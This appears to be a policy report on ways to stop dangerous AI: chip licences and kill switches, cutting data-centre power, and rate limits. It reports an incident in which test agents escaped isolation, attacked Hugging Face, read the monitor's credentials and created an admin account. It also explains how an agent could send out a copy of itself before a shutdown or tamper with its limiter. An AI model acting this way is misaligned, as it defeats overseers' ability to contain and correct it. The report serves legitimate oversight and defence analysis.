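Someone who steals the issuer's private key can sign as many licences as they want without touching the chips. If the licence check is in firmware, the manufacturer's firmware-signing key must also be protected, because an attacker who has it could install firmware that doesn't require a licence.

In the embedded version, the public key is part of the circuit, so nobody can replace it. This also means the issuer cannot cancel a stolen private key on chips that have already left the factory. Petrie suggests using a separate key for each batch, so that one theft exposes only one batch. If a private key were destroyed, its chips would stop permanently, so the issuer needs backups in several places.

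Several parties could share control by each holding a key. If five governments do so and a licence needs all five signatures, a thief has to steal five keys to forge a licence, but any one government can stop every chip by refusing to sign. If a licence needs only three signatures, three stolen keys are enough to forge it, and three governments have to refuse before the chips stop. In general, when a licence needs k signatures out of n, k stolen keys can forge it and n − k + 1 refusals can block it, so requiring more signatures makes licences harder to forge but easier to block.

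The main political obstacle is the power to block the chips. Ansari rates remote disablement as politically speculative, because few countries would let a foreign government switch off their computers. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and often serves as the model for AI treaties, cannot remotely shut down a reactor.

### Chips already sold and smuggled

Embedded off-switches would not affect the chips in use today, and Ansari's figures suggest that chips with them could take most of a decade to develop and spread. Their share of computing power could then rise quickly. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had security blocks, older chips would supply less than 4% of the total after four years. But those older chips could still do almost as much computation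 as before, and better algorithms would let them achieve more with it.

A firmware licence could cover older chips if their owners installed it. Governments could order them to, or manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. Petrie also suggests giving owners who install it favourable treatment under export rules when they buy more chips. None of this would sway an owner who has no warranty and buys from smugglers.

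The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for chip tracking, estimates that 140,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. A licensed chip would work there only until its licence ran out, unless the smuggler deceived the issuer into renewing it, for example by applying through a front company that claimed the chip was in Singapore. To refuse such an application, the issuer needs a way to find out where the chip is.

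### Location checks

One way to check a chip's location is to time a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip, or at least its key, is at most 1,500 km from the server, because no signal can travel more than 3,000 km in that time and the message had to go there and back. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, since the owner may have delayed it or the network may be busy.

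Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

A location check provides information but doesn't affect whether the chip runs. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats it as one of three ways to detect export violations, along with checks on who uses a chip and what they use it for. For enforcement, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes chips that deactivate themselves or limit their functions when they enter an unauthorised area. An issuer could also refuse the next licence to any chip that fails its location check. With either method, a slow network could cause a shutdown, so the owner would need time to prove where the chip was.

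### Limits on linking chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. A chip that could exchange data quickly with only a few other approved chips would still be useful for smaller jobs. RAND calls this restriction a "Fixed Set". A related proposal, from a request for comments by the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would limit traffic outside an approved group of chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second.

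In ordinary training, chips exchange updates to all the model's parameters after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, the updates total 20 gigabytes and take at least 20 seconds to send at the proposed limit. If the calculation for each step takes two seconds, the chips spend more than 90% of their time waiting.

Newer training methods avoid most of this delay. Ansari mentions INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on chips that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. At that interval, a 20-second exchange would take up less than 1% of the time. Such methods have worked at 10 billion parameters, but nobody knows yet whether they can produce the most capable models. Nobody has calculated which limit would block leading training runs and still allow ordinary scientific computing.

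Limits on linking chips also do little to constrain agents that already exist. A trained model can run within one approved group of chips, and copies in different groups can work together by exchanging text, which needs very little bandwidth.

### Flexible hardware guarantees

The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) proposes chips with flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), which could enforce more detailed rules than "run" or "stop". Several countries would agree on the rules, such as a limit on the type or size of computation, and certified firmware on the chip would check each computation against them.

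In the version that Ansari reviews, a second processor sits in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and monitors every instruction and all the data that goes in or out. It could record how much compute and which data a training run used. By accounting for all of the chip's work, it could also prove that the chip had not performed a forbidden computation. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the processor would erase its secret keys and could blow fuses that permanently disable the chip.

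Checks in one place are easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but one successful attack defeats them all. The second processor might also slow the chip down, and no published study measures by how much. The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to be less secure. They also think fully automatic enforcement on the chip is unlikely, partly because governments would see it as violating their sovereignty.

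Ansari rates the mechanisms by how close they are to use. "Near-term" ones need engineering work but no fundamental research, while "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built.

| Mechanism | Could it stop a chip? | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Location check by message delay, in software | No | Near-term |
| Limit on cluster size, set outside the chip | No | Near-term |
| Off-switch built into the chip | Yes | Requires R&D |
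| FlexHEG | Yes, if the rules call for it | Requires R&D |
| Limit on links, built into the chip | No | Speculative |
| Training that needs signatures from several parties | It would block the training run | Speculative |

A firmware licence might be ready sooner than an off-switch built into the circuits. Ansari considers licensing a near-term option if it builds on the security features that chips like the H100 already have, though RAND warns that those features do not protect the chip from physical attack.

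### The dispute over kill switches

PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia* reports that China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in the summer of 2025 to explain whether its H20 chips had hidden access. NVIDIA denied it, and its chief security officer, David Reber, then argued against building such access into chips at all in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

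Reber mainly argues that a built-in switch would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". NVIDIA's chips run in hospital scanners and air-traffic radar, so a misused switch could put lives at risk. Reber also cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip that let the government read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and it damaged public trust. Reber adds that owners should control what they buy, and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

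Some of these objections do not apply to chip licences. A licence scheme with published rules is not a secret backdoor, and unlike the Clipper Chip it would not let the issuer read anything. The scanners and radar could be exempt, because CNAS recommends such mechanisms mainly for specialised data-centre chips. NVIDIA's point about ownership is also weaker because the company restricted cryptocurrency mining on its own products in 2021.

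The single point of failure is a stronger objection. Petrie's design removes it from the chip, but every chip still depends on an issuer, and a stolen key or server failure there could affect them all. Shared keys and longer licences reduce this risk but don't remove it. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how likely someone is to need to stop many chips that they cannot reach any other way.

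Supporters hope to win chipmakers over with incentives. In a second report, CNAS (2024) recommended public money for research and a promise to exempt exported chips with approved security features from new restrictions.

### What Congress and NVIDIA had done by December 2026

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, avoids the dispute over kill switches by not requiring one. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process and left throttling to a later study.

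The act mainly concerns the location of chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: inspections, statements by companies, and signals from the chip. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. He had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment.

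By then the Senate had put the act into its version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to keep the act in the final version, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the bill, as it has every year for half a century. The act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced AI chips. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

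NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software already estimates a chip's location from server data and message delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the free software.

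Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the estimated number smuggled into China in 2024. NVIDIA also plans to inspect chips after delivery but, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, has not announced any penalties for customers who break the rules. If the software shows that a chip has gone to the wrong country, someone still has to seize the chip or cut off its electricity to stop it.

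## Can rationing or cutting electricity stop an AI?

Cutting off the electricity stops any chip, licensed or smuggled. But data centres contain a lot of equipment that keeps chips running when the supply fails, so anyone who wants to stop an AI this way has to know which building it is in and open the right switch. Rationing electricity only slows an AI, usually by a smaller percentage than the reduction in power.

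### The limit set by physics

Physics sets a minimum energy for one basic step of computing, and no agent could get around it. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, this is:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

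NVIDIA's H100 draws up to 700 watts and does at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is about 240 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. A single operation can erase many bits, but even if each one erased a thousand, the chip would still use about 240,000 times the minimum.

Chips could therefore become far more efficient before reaching a physical limit on how much computing they can do with the same electricity. A machine that never erased information could in principle use even less energy than Landauer's minimum, so any useful limit on energy has to come from the people who control the supply.

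### From the grid to the chip

*Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual route of electricity through a data centre. A transformer lowers the voltage of the incoming supply to between 11,000 and 15,000 volts, and switchgear, a set of large breakers and switches, distributes the power around the building. Another transformer lowers the voltage to about 400 volts. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which contains batteries, to the racks that hold the servers.

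The backup generators connect at the higher of these two voltages, and the batteries sit closer to the servers. Opening a breaker on the grid side of both doesn't stop the servers, because the batteries take over at once and the generators follow.

| Where to cut | Who can do it | How fast | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid line or substation | The utility, often on the grid operator's orders | About a tenth of a second after the command | The whole site, if it has batteries and generators |
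| Main switchgear | The site's engineers | About a tenth of a second after the command | Everything with backup power |
| Generators | The site's engineers | Seconds | The servers, until the batteries run out |
| UPS | The site's engineers | At once, if they also open its bypass | Any rack with its own battery |
| Rack | A technician, or a remote command | Seconds, or minutes on foot | All the other racks |
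| Chip | Whoever controls the server or a circuit in the chip | Microseconds to seconds | Everything else in the building |

A common type of uninterruptible power supply (UPS) has a bypass that carries power around its main converters to save energy. Switching off only the converters could leave power flowing through the bypass.

Meier and colleagues give typical battery times of 1 to 2 minutes for the largest cloud companies' data centres, 5 minutes for centres that rent out space or cloud services, and 10 to 15 minutes for those that serve financial customers. Generators last far longer. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and an owner can extend that by having more delivered.

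Centres that only train AI models often have no uninterruptible power supply (UPS) for their servers. They regularly save a copy of the training run's state, called a checkpoint, and restart from it after a power failure. Such a centre may stop as soon as the grid supply fails, which makes it easier to shut down than a centre that serves customers.

Newer server rack designs may make it harder to stop an AI by cutting its power. Meier and colleagues describe a design with a battery unit in every rack, from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes server designs. An engineer who cuts power to a hall of these racks still has to disconnect hundreds of small batteries or wait for them to run down.

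Backup power therefore works against anyone trying to stop an AI, because it keeps the AI running when the normal supply is lost. The best place to cut power is between the backups and the servers. Many data centres already have an emergency power-off button there, which cuts both the normal supply and the batteries to protect people from fire or electric shock. If the button's circuit is not connected to the network, an AI agent cannot block it.

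Shutdown equipment that connects to a network can be attacked. In 2017, attackers used malware called TRITON against the safety controllers meant to shut down a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in an emergency.

### How much a power cap slows an AI

A power cap limits how much electricity a chip, a rack or a building may draw. To work out how much power a building's cap leaves for computing, an operator must subtract the power used for cooling and lighting. Engineers measure this overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Meier and colleagues report an industry average PUE of about 1.56, and 1.09 for Google's data centres.

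Suppose a data centre may draw at most 100 megawatts. With a PUE of 1.56, about 64 megawatts reach the computing equipment. A server with eight H100s uses a little over 10 kilowatts at full load, or about 1.3 kilowatts per accelerator, so the site can run about 49,000 accelerators. With Google's PUE, it could run about 71,000. Better cooling alone would allow over 40% more computing under the same cap.

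If the cap falls to 50 megawatts, the operator could switch off half the accelerators and lose half the computing. It would usually lose less by slowing all of them. The power a chip uses for switching its transistors is proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage:

power ∝ f × V²

A slower chip can run at a lower voltage. If the voltage falls in proportion to the clock speed, power falls with the cube of the speed, so a chip given half the power keeps 0.5^(1/3), or 79%, of its speed. Real chips don't achieve this over their whole range, because they need a minimum voltage to work and some of their power use doesn't depend on clock speed.

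McDonald and colleagues at MIT and Northeastern University measured the effect of capping chips' power in *Great Power, Great Responsibility* (2022) by training the language model BERT on NVIDIA's V100 chips. Lowering the cap from 250 to 150 watts made training take 6.8% longer on average and use 13.7% less energy. Average power therefore fell by about 19%, while speed fell by only about 6%. Average power fell by less than the 40% cut in the cap because the chips had not been drawing the full 250 watts all the time.

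These chips are old and the model is small, so the exact figures won't carry over to current systems, but the general pattern probably will. The effect on a working agent may be even smaller, because memory speed often limits text generation more than clock speed does. A mild power cap can save electricity, but it would hardly restrict the agent.

A lower cap would have more effect, but rationing energy, like a token budget, hardly restricts short actions. If the chip in the earlier example draws 700 watts while it writes 40 tokens per second, each token takes 17.5 joules. Writing a 100-token command to delete a database takes 1,750 joules, about what an electric kettle uses in one second.

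How hard a power cap is to bypass depends on where it takes effect. An administrator can set a chip's cap with a command on the server, and an agent with administrator rights could raise it. A small breaker on the rack's supply is harder to bypass, but it can't ration power, because it trips and cuts off all the servers if they draw too much for too long.

### What Texas requires of large electricity users

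Texas can already cut power to some large data centres in an emergency under Senate Bill 6, which the state passed in 2025 to protect its grid rather than for AI safety. According to Utility Dive, an executive at the power company NRG said the law could prevent a repeat of the February 2021 freeze, when millions of households lost power while nearby industrial sites kept running.

The law works through local utilities and ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid. If supply runs so short that ERCOT orders "firm load shed", utilities disconnect customers who normally have guaranteed power. *Large Load Demand Management Service*, a section of the Texas Utilities Code, requires a plan for curtailing power to customers on the high-voltage transmission network in such an event. Any equipment needed for this must be installed before the customer is connected. According to Utility Dive, the requirement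 applies to sites of 75 megawatts or more that connect from January 2026.

Large customers also have to disclose backup generators that could supply at least half of their site's demand, according to slides from the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025), which writes the detailed rules. When ERCOT has used up nearly all the reserves it can buy, it may have the utility order these customers to cut their demand. But the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) lets them run their backup generators instead. This helps the grid just as much, but it doesn't help somebody trying to stop an AI, because a data centre on its own generators computes as much as before.

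The law also creates a voluntary service in which large users compete to be paid for reducing demand. A House committee's version of the bill required at least 24 hours' notice, which is much more practical before a forecast storm than when an AI agent becomes dangerous.

*Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (Boldt, 2026) reports that the commission voted on 12 March 2026 to publish a draft rule on connecting new sites of 75 megawatts or more. The commission has also adopted a rule for large users that share a site with an existing power plant. That rule, published by the Texas Secretary of State, gives ERCOT 120 days to study each arrangement and the commission another 60 days to decide.

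One decision concerned a second data-centre load from the company Crusoe at the Goodnight Wind farm. The law firm White & Case reports that the load must disconnect fully from the ERCOT system when ERCOT orders it to during a transmission emergency. The order follows a 30-minute curtailment rule, and the owner gets no compensation. The commissioners treated the risk to the data centre's hardware as a commercial trade-off the owner had accepted in return for a faster connection. According to Utility Dive, they also refused to let the second load stay on while the first was curtailed, because that would leave less of the wind farm's power for the grid.

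In testimony to Missouri's Public Service Commission, Eubanks (2025), one of the commission's engineers, proposed a simpler rule that would let utilities interrupt power to large users in grid emergencies "under the same circumstances as any other customer".

### Using the same powers for AI safety

The Texas rules show that a government can require a site to have a working off-switch as a condition of connecting to the grid, and can enforce this before the site opens. The case for using electricity in AI safety builds on that. A data centre of several hundred megawatts needs land, transformers and a grid connection, which are hard to hide or move. Its owner must also deal with a utility and a regulator years before the first chip arrives.

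The mildest proposal would require an owner who asks for a large electricity connection to disclose whether the site will train or run advanced models, who its main customers are, and how somebody could shut it down. Regulators have asked similar questions before. Quebec's public utility, Hydro-Québec, charges a separate rate for cryptocurrency mining of 50 kilowatts or more, so it has to know what its customers use their computers for.

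A stricter version would make the connection depend on the answers. A site could get faster service, or permission to expand, only after an inspector had tested its shutdown equipment. Grid connections are scarce, so owners would have a strong reason to cooperate. The change would also be timely, since Utility Dive reports that the U.S. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has found most grid operators' rules for large users inadequate and told them to write new ones.

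The strictest proposal is a legal power to cut electricity to a named site when an AI there is causing serious harm. Hydro-Québec can already make cryptocurrency miners reduce demand to 5% of their recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. A rule for AI would need to allow much shorter notice, cover backup generators, and specify who may give the order and on what evidence. Grid engineers can't judge whether a model is dangerous, so another authority would have to decide. The legal power would be easy to abuse, for example against a company that had annoyed the government.

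Disclosure seems worth having even if nobody uses the stricter powers. Without it, officials in an emergency would have to find out which buildings run advanced models and how many backup batteries each site has while the harm was under way.

### Emergency shutdown and how to verify it

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, discuss what governments would need to stop dangerous AI quickly. They consider shutting down an AI relatively straightforward if it runs only in data centres. They rate data-centre controls as technologically ready, and controls built into chips as lacking even working prototypes. By that measure, governments could cut power to a data centre years before they could rely on controls built into chips.

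People have to find an AI before they can cut off its electricity. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing its internet addresses. They also suggest making it harder for an AI to spread, for instance by having cloud companies and banks check that each new customer is a person. They warn that tracking a rogue AI could be very difficult or impossible if many copies were running on home computers or on machines it had broken into.

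For an AI that has spread this far, they list shutting down parts of the grid, using electromagnetic pulse weapons to disable electronics over a wide area, and launching widespread cyberattacks. They describe these as topics for research and say it is unclear whether any would work. Shutting down the grid would do more harm than good in most imaginable cases, because homes and water pumps would lose power at once while laptops kept running for hours and data centres with generators for longer.

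Countries that agreed to a shutdown would want to check that the others had complied. Electricity use is good evidence of compliance at very large sites. Barnett and colleagues propose using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a chip factory has closed, and they rate this method as ready. Closing the factory would stop it from making new chips, but the chips already sold would keep working.

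It is harder to verify that a data centre has closed. A grid meter doesn't measure what the site's own generators produce, so inspectors would need to meter those too or check the chips in person. Someone could also have moved the chips before the meter reading fell.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. They argue that hidden sites may be hard to detect and that newer training methods let many sites work together. They also doubt that power use alone can reveal what a chip is calculating if a government is trying to hide it. An inspector could tell from a meter that a site was busy, but not whether it was training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather.

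### How little electricity an AI can live on

Using the earlier figures of 1.3 kilowatts per accelerator and a PUE of 1.56, sites of different sizes need roughly this much power:

| Site | Accelerators | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| One server | 8 | 16 kilowatts |
| A small data centre | 5,000 | 10 megawatts |
| A site at the Texas threshold | 37,000 | 75 megawatts |
| The largest planned sites | 740,000 | 1.5 gigawatts |

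Scher and Thiergart give the example of a 5,000-chip site that could join a larger training run. Eight such sites would together hold more accelerators than one site at the Texas threshold, but each would be far below that threshold.

Running a trained model takes even less electricity. The electrical connection in many American houses could supply one server, and so could a modest diesel generator. At the example chip's upper limit of 3,000 tokens per second, eight chips could support about 600 simultaneous conversations at 40 tokens per second each. Control over electricity can therefore restrict large training runs and services with many users, but it won't stop an agent that already has a copy running somewhere nobody suspects.

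An agent can also send out a copy of itself during the shutdown. The example model's active parameters take up 50 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in 40 seconds. If its full parameters are several times larger, the transfer takes a few minutes. If the power is cut on the grid side, batteries can keep the agent running for about that long, and generators for hours. Operators should therefore disconnect the site's network before cutting the power. This is quick, does not affect the grid, and prevents the agent from sending anything out.

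Cutting the power doesn't erase the model's parameters, which are stored on disk. If a training run saves a checkpoint every hour, a mistaken shutdown loses at most an hour of work. But anyone who restores the power can restart the same model. Many servers restart automatically when power returns, so to keep the model off, somebody has to lock the breaker open, as electricians do before they work on a circuit, and take control of the disks.

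### What a sudden shutdown can break

A grid has to match supply and demand from second to second. If a large user suddenly disconnects, generators briefly produce too much, and voltage and frequency rise. Energy Central's *AI power demand creates 'high likelihood, high impact' grid risks* reports that dozens of data centres in Virginia disconnected at once in 2024, cutting demand by 1.5 gigawatts, and that the grid barely absorbed the drop. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, warns that such a shock could set off a chain of outages.

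The disconnection in Virginia was automatic. Data centres switch to backup power when the grid's voltage leaves a safe range, and many can react to the same disturbance. Meier and colleagues expect single sites of up to 1.5 gigawatts, so an emergency stop at one of the largest could cause a drop in demand as big as the one in Virginia.

AI sites already produce abrupt swings in electricity demand during normal use. During a checkpoint, all the accelerators in a training run pause and then resume together. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers*, cite a NERC measurement of a 50-megawatt block at a 200-megawatt training site. The block's demand changed by as much as 1.9 per unit per second over about 250 milliseconds. If one unit means the block's full 50 megawatts, that is 95 megawatts per second, or about 24 megawatts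 in a quarter of a second.

Grid operators want to limit such swings. The *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026) from CAISO, California's grid operator, would limit how fast large users can change their demand and require them to stay connected through brief disturbances. Both requirements make sense for the grid, but an emergency stop for an AI is the kind of abrupt change they are meant to prevent. At a limit of 100 megawatts per minute, for example, a 1.5-gigawatt site would need 15 minutes to shut down. If the rules allowed it, the site's operators could first cut power to the part where they know the dangerous agent is running, then shut down the rest gradually.

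Many data centres rent space to several customers, so cutting the power to stop a dangerous agent may also shut down a hospital's records or a bank's payments. Separate breakers for each customer would help if the agent and the hospital's systems ran on different racks. But cloud companies often run different customers' work on the same machines, and a breaker can't then cut off one customer without the others. Officials will be more reluctant to cut the power as society comes to depend more on these services. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists human dependence among the reasons a simple off-switch may not be enough.

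Even a perfect shutdown stops only the model, not the actions it has already started elsewhere. Suppose an agent has placed an order with a chemical supplier, launched a program on a rented server in another country, and scheduled a bank transfer for the next morning. Because other people's machines are carrying them out, all three will go ahead after the agent's chips lose power unless someone finds and cancels each one. The transfer is the easiest to cancel, but only because the bank has not yet sent the money.

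## What do delays and rate limits buy?

A bank transfer scheduled for the next morning can be cancelled overnight. Operators can add a waiting period on purpose to create this kind of time, or set a rate limit so that an agent does less before someone steps in. How much either helps depends on how quickly people notice a problem and stop it.

### Counting the actions before a stop

The response time runs from the first harmful action until the system has stopped. Somebody or something has to notice the problem, somebody has to decide what to do, and the stop itself takes time. The number of actions an agent can take in that period is at most:

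actions before a stop = rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

If an agent takes 10 actions a second and the response takes 15 minutes, or 900 seconds, the agent can take 9,000 actions in that time. A limit of one action every 30 seconds reduces that to 30.

A lower rate reduces the number of actions taken while people notice a problem, decide what to do and stop the system, while better monitoring shortens only the time to notice. Suppose the 15 minutes consist of 10 to notice, 4 to decide and 1 to stop. Halving the rate cuts the 9,000 actions to 4,500, but halving the time to notice cuts them only to 6,000. Even instant detection would leave 3,000.

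A rate limit helps less if the monitor raises an alarm only after a certain number of suspicious actions. If the threshold is 50, an agent taking 10 such actions a second triggers the alarm after 5 seconds, and an agent taking one every 30 seconds triggers it after 25 minutes. Both have taken 50 actions by then, so the limit only reduces the number taken after the alarm. If staff need five more minutes to decide and stop the agent, the fast one takes another 3,000 actions and the slow one another 10.

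Lower rate limits and faster monitoring don't help when the first action does the harm. The agent at PocketOS erased the firm's database with one request. A limit of one action every 30 seconds would have let that request through, and a monitor watching completed actions would have reported the deletion too late to prevent it.

### The response time in the Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could break into software. The agents were supposed to work without internet access or contact with each other, but they got around both restrictions. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood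 Research, which studies AI safety.

The dates below come from the technical report by OpenAI and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to the agents' activity, and staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 to 7 July | OpenAI investigates an outage, finds that agents have taken over an internal server, rebuilds it and restarts its hacking tests |
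| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from a Hugging Face server |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing which model carried it out |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin stopping the test |
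| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were probably responsible for the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public |

OpenAI began the shutdown about 8 days and 13 hours after the agents first obtained data at Hugging Face. It spent 97% of that time not noticing the activity, and the remaining five and a half hours deciding what to do and beginning to stop it. The agents had reached the internet three days earlier, so the response was even slower if measured from then. OpenAI did not report that all work with that family of models was shut down until 23 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down another version.

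The 27 June alert about the agents came two weeks before the attack, but the staff decided to let the test continue. OpenAI says some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Leaders who handled the July outage also didn't know the significance of what another team had seen in May, when agents were already exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.

Hugging Face later reconstructed the attackers' actions from its records. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, they took about 17,600 actions in four and a half days. On 11 July, the busiest day, they took 7,677, or one every 11 seconds. At that rate, the agents could have taken about 66,000 actions before OpenAI began to stop them.

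The agents took far fewer actions because the attack faded before OpenAI noticed it. Wijk and colleagues report that many agents' runs, including those of all the central coordinators they identified, had ended by the morning of 12 July. Hugging Face also detected and responded to the intrusion. The number of actions is a poor measure of the damage. According to the account in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets.

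Faster monitoring would have helped much more here than a lower rate. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something serious, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. In that hour, the agents could take about 320 actions at the busiest day's rate. To get the same reduction from a rate limit alone, OpenAI would have had to allow only one action every 38 minutes, which would make an agent useless for most work. But the hour begins only when the monitor flags the activity, and both times are OpenAI's goals, not response times it has achieved.

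The time between an alert and a stop matters too. After the alert on 19 July and before the stop began, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's systems, including some credentials for the monitoring tool. An agent that can interfere with its monitor can delay detection, so the monitor needs the same protection from the agent as the limit does. At 16:48, an agent also created an administrator account, which staff deleted eight hours later.

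A limit on each agent would have done little, because there were so many of them. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. On the busiest day, the attacking agents averaged only about 11 recorded actions each. Even a limit of one action a minute for each agent would have allowed 700 agents about a million actions a day, so the limit has to cover all the copies together.

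### Token buckets

Few jobs need actions at an even pace. An agent may read a long document for several minutes and then change twenty files at once. A token bucket allows such bursts but limits the average rate. The tokens are permits, not the pieces of text that a model writes. Each action uses one permit, and new permits arrive at a fixed rate until the bucket is full. When the bucket is empty, the agent has to wait.

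Suppose a bucket holds 20 permits and gains one every 30 seconds. After ten idle minutes it is full. The agent can then take 20 actions at once, followed by one every 30 seconds, so in 15 minutes it can take 20 + 30 = 50. In general:

actions before a stop ≤ bucket size + refill rate × response time

The bucket size matters because nobody can respond in the middle of a burst. Twenty deletions in one second finish before the first alarm goes off. The operator can limit such bursts by requiring more permits for dangerous actions. If a deletion requires 20 permits, the agent in the example can make at most two deletions in 15 minutes, but it can still read 50 files instead.

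A token bucket is a hard limit only if the agent cannot change the bucket's counter, clock or refill rate, and cannot act without taking a permit from it. A good place for the bucket is a separate server that holds the passwords the agent needs for its work. The agent sends each request to this server, which takes a permit and carries out the request. If the agent has its own copy of a password, as the one at PocketOS did, it can act without a permit. The counter must also keep its value after a restart, or the agent could get a full bucket by crashing the server.

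A separate program on the same machine offers weaker protection. In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) runs the program that checks an agent's actions in its own process and compiles its main rules into the code, so that the agent cannot edit them. Fokou sent 280 hostile requests straight to the checker, as if an attacker fully controlled the agent, and the default version blocked 98.9% of them. But Fokou assumes that an attacker cannot run code on the host machine outside the agent system.

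That assumption would have been wrong at OpenAI. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its test environment, so it could probably have changed any limiter running there. OpenAI's network controls, which were separate, still blocked the agent's next attempt to reach the internet, but the agent got out through an internal service that had internet access. A limiter on a separate server is therefore useful only if every other route is closed or has its own limit.

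A rate limit can also remove a warning sign. The July outage happened because the agents overloaded an internal server, and staff discovered what the agents had done to it while restoring service. A rate limit might have kept the server running and the agents undiscovered for longer. A limiter should therefore report every agent that keeps running out of permits.

### Data leaving a site

A cap on outbound data works like a cap on actions, but it limits the number of bits sent per second. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A thief would need about 9 days to copy it out at 10 megabits per second, and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

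| Data | Size | Time at 10 megabits per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A password or key | 1 kilobyte | Under 1 millisecond | 8 milliseconds |
| A dataset that agents copied from Hugging Face | 731 megabytes | 10 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| Active parameters of the example model | 50 gigabytes | 11 hours | 4.6 days |
| A model with a trillion parameters | 1 terabyte | 9.3 days | 93 days |

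The limit has to be low enough that defenders can notice and stop a theft before it finishes. If a theft went unnoticed for as long as the attack on Hugging Face did, a thief could take more than 90% of the terabyte at 10 megabits per second, but only about 9% at 1 megabit per second. A partial copy of a model is usually of little use, but the thief could copy the whole model sooner by compressing the parameters first. Storing each parameter in half a byte halves the time, often with little loss of ability.

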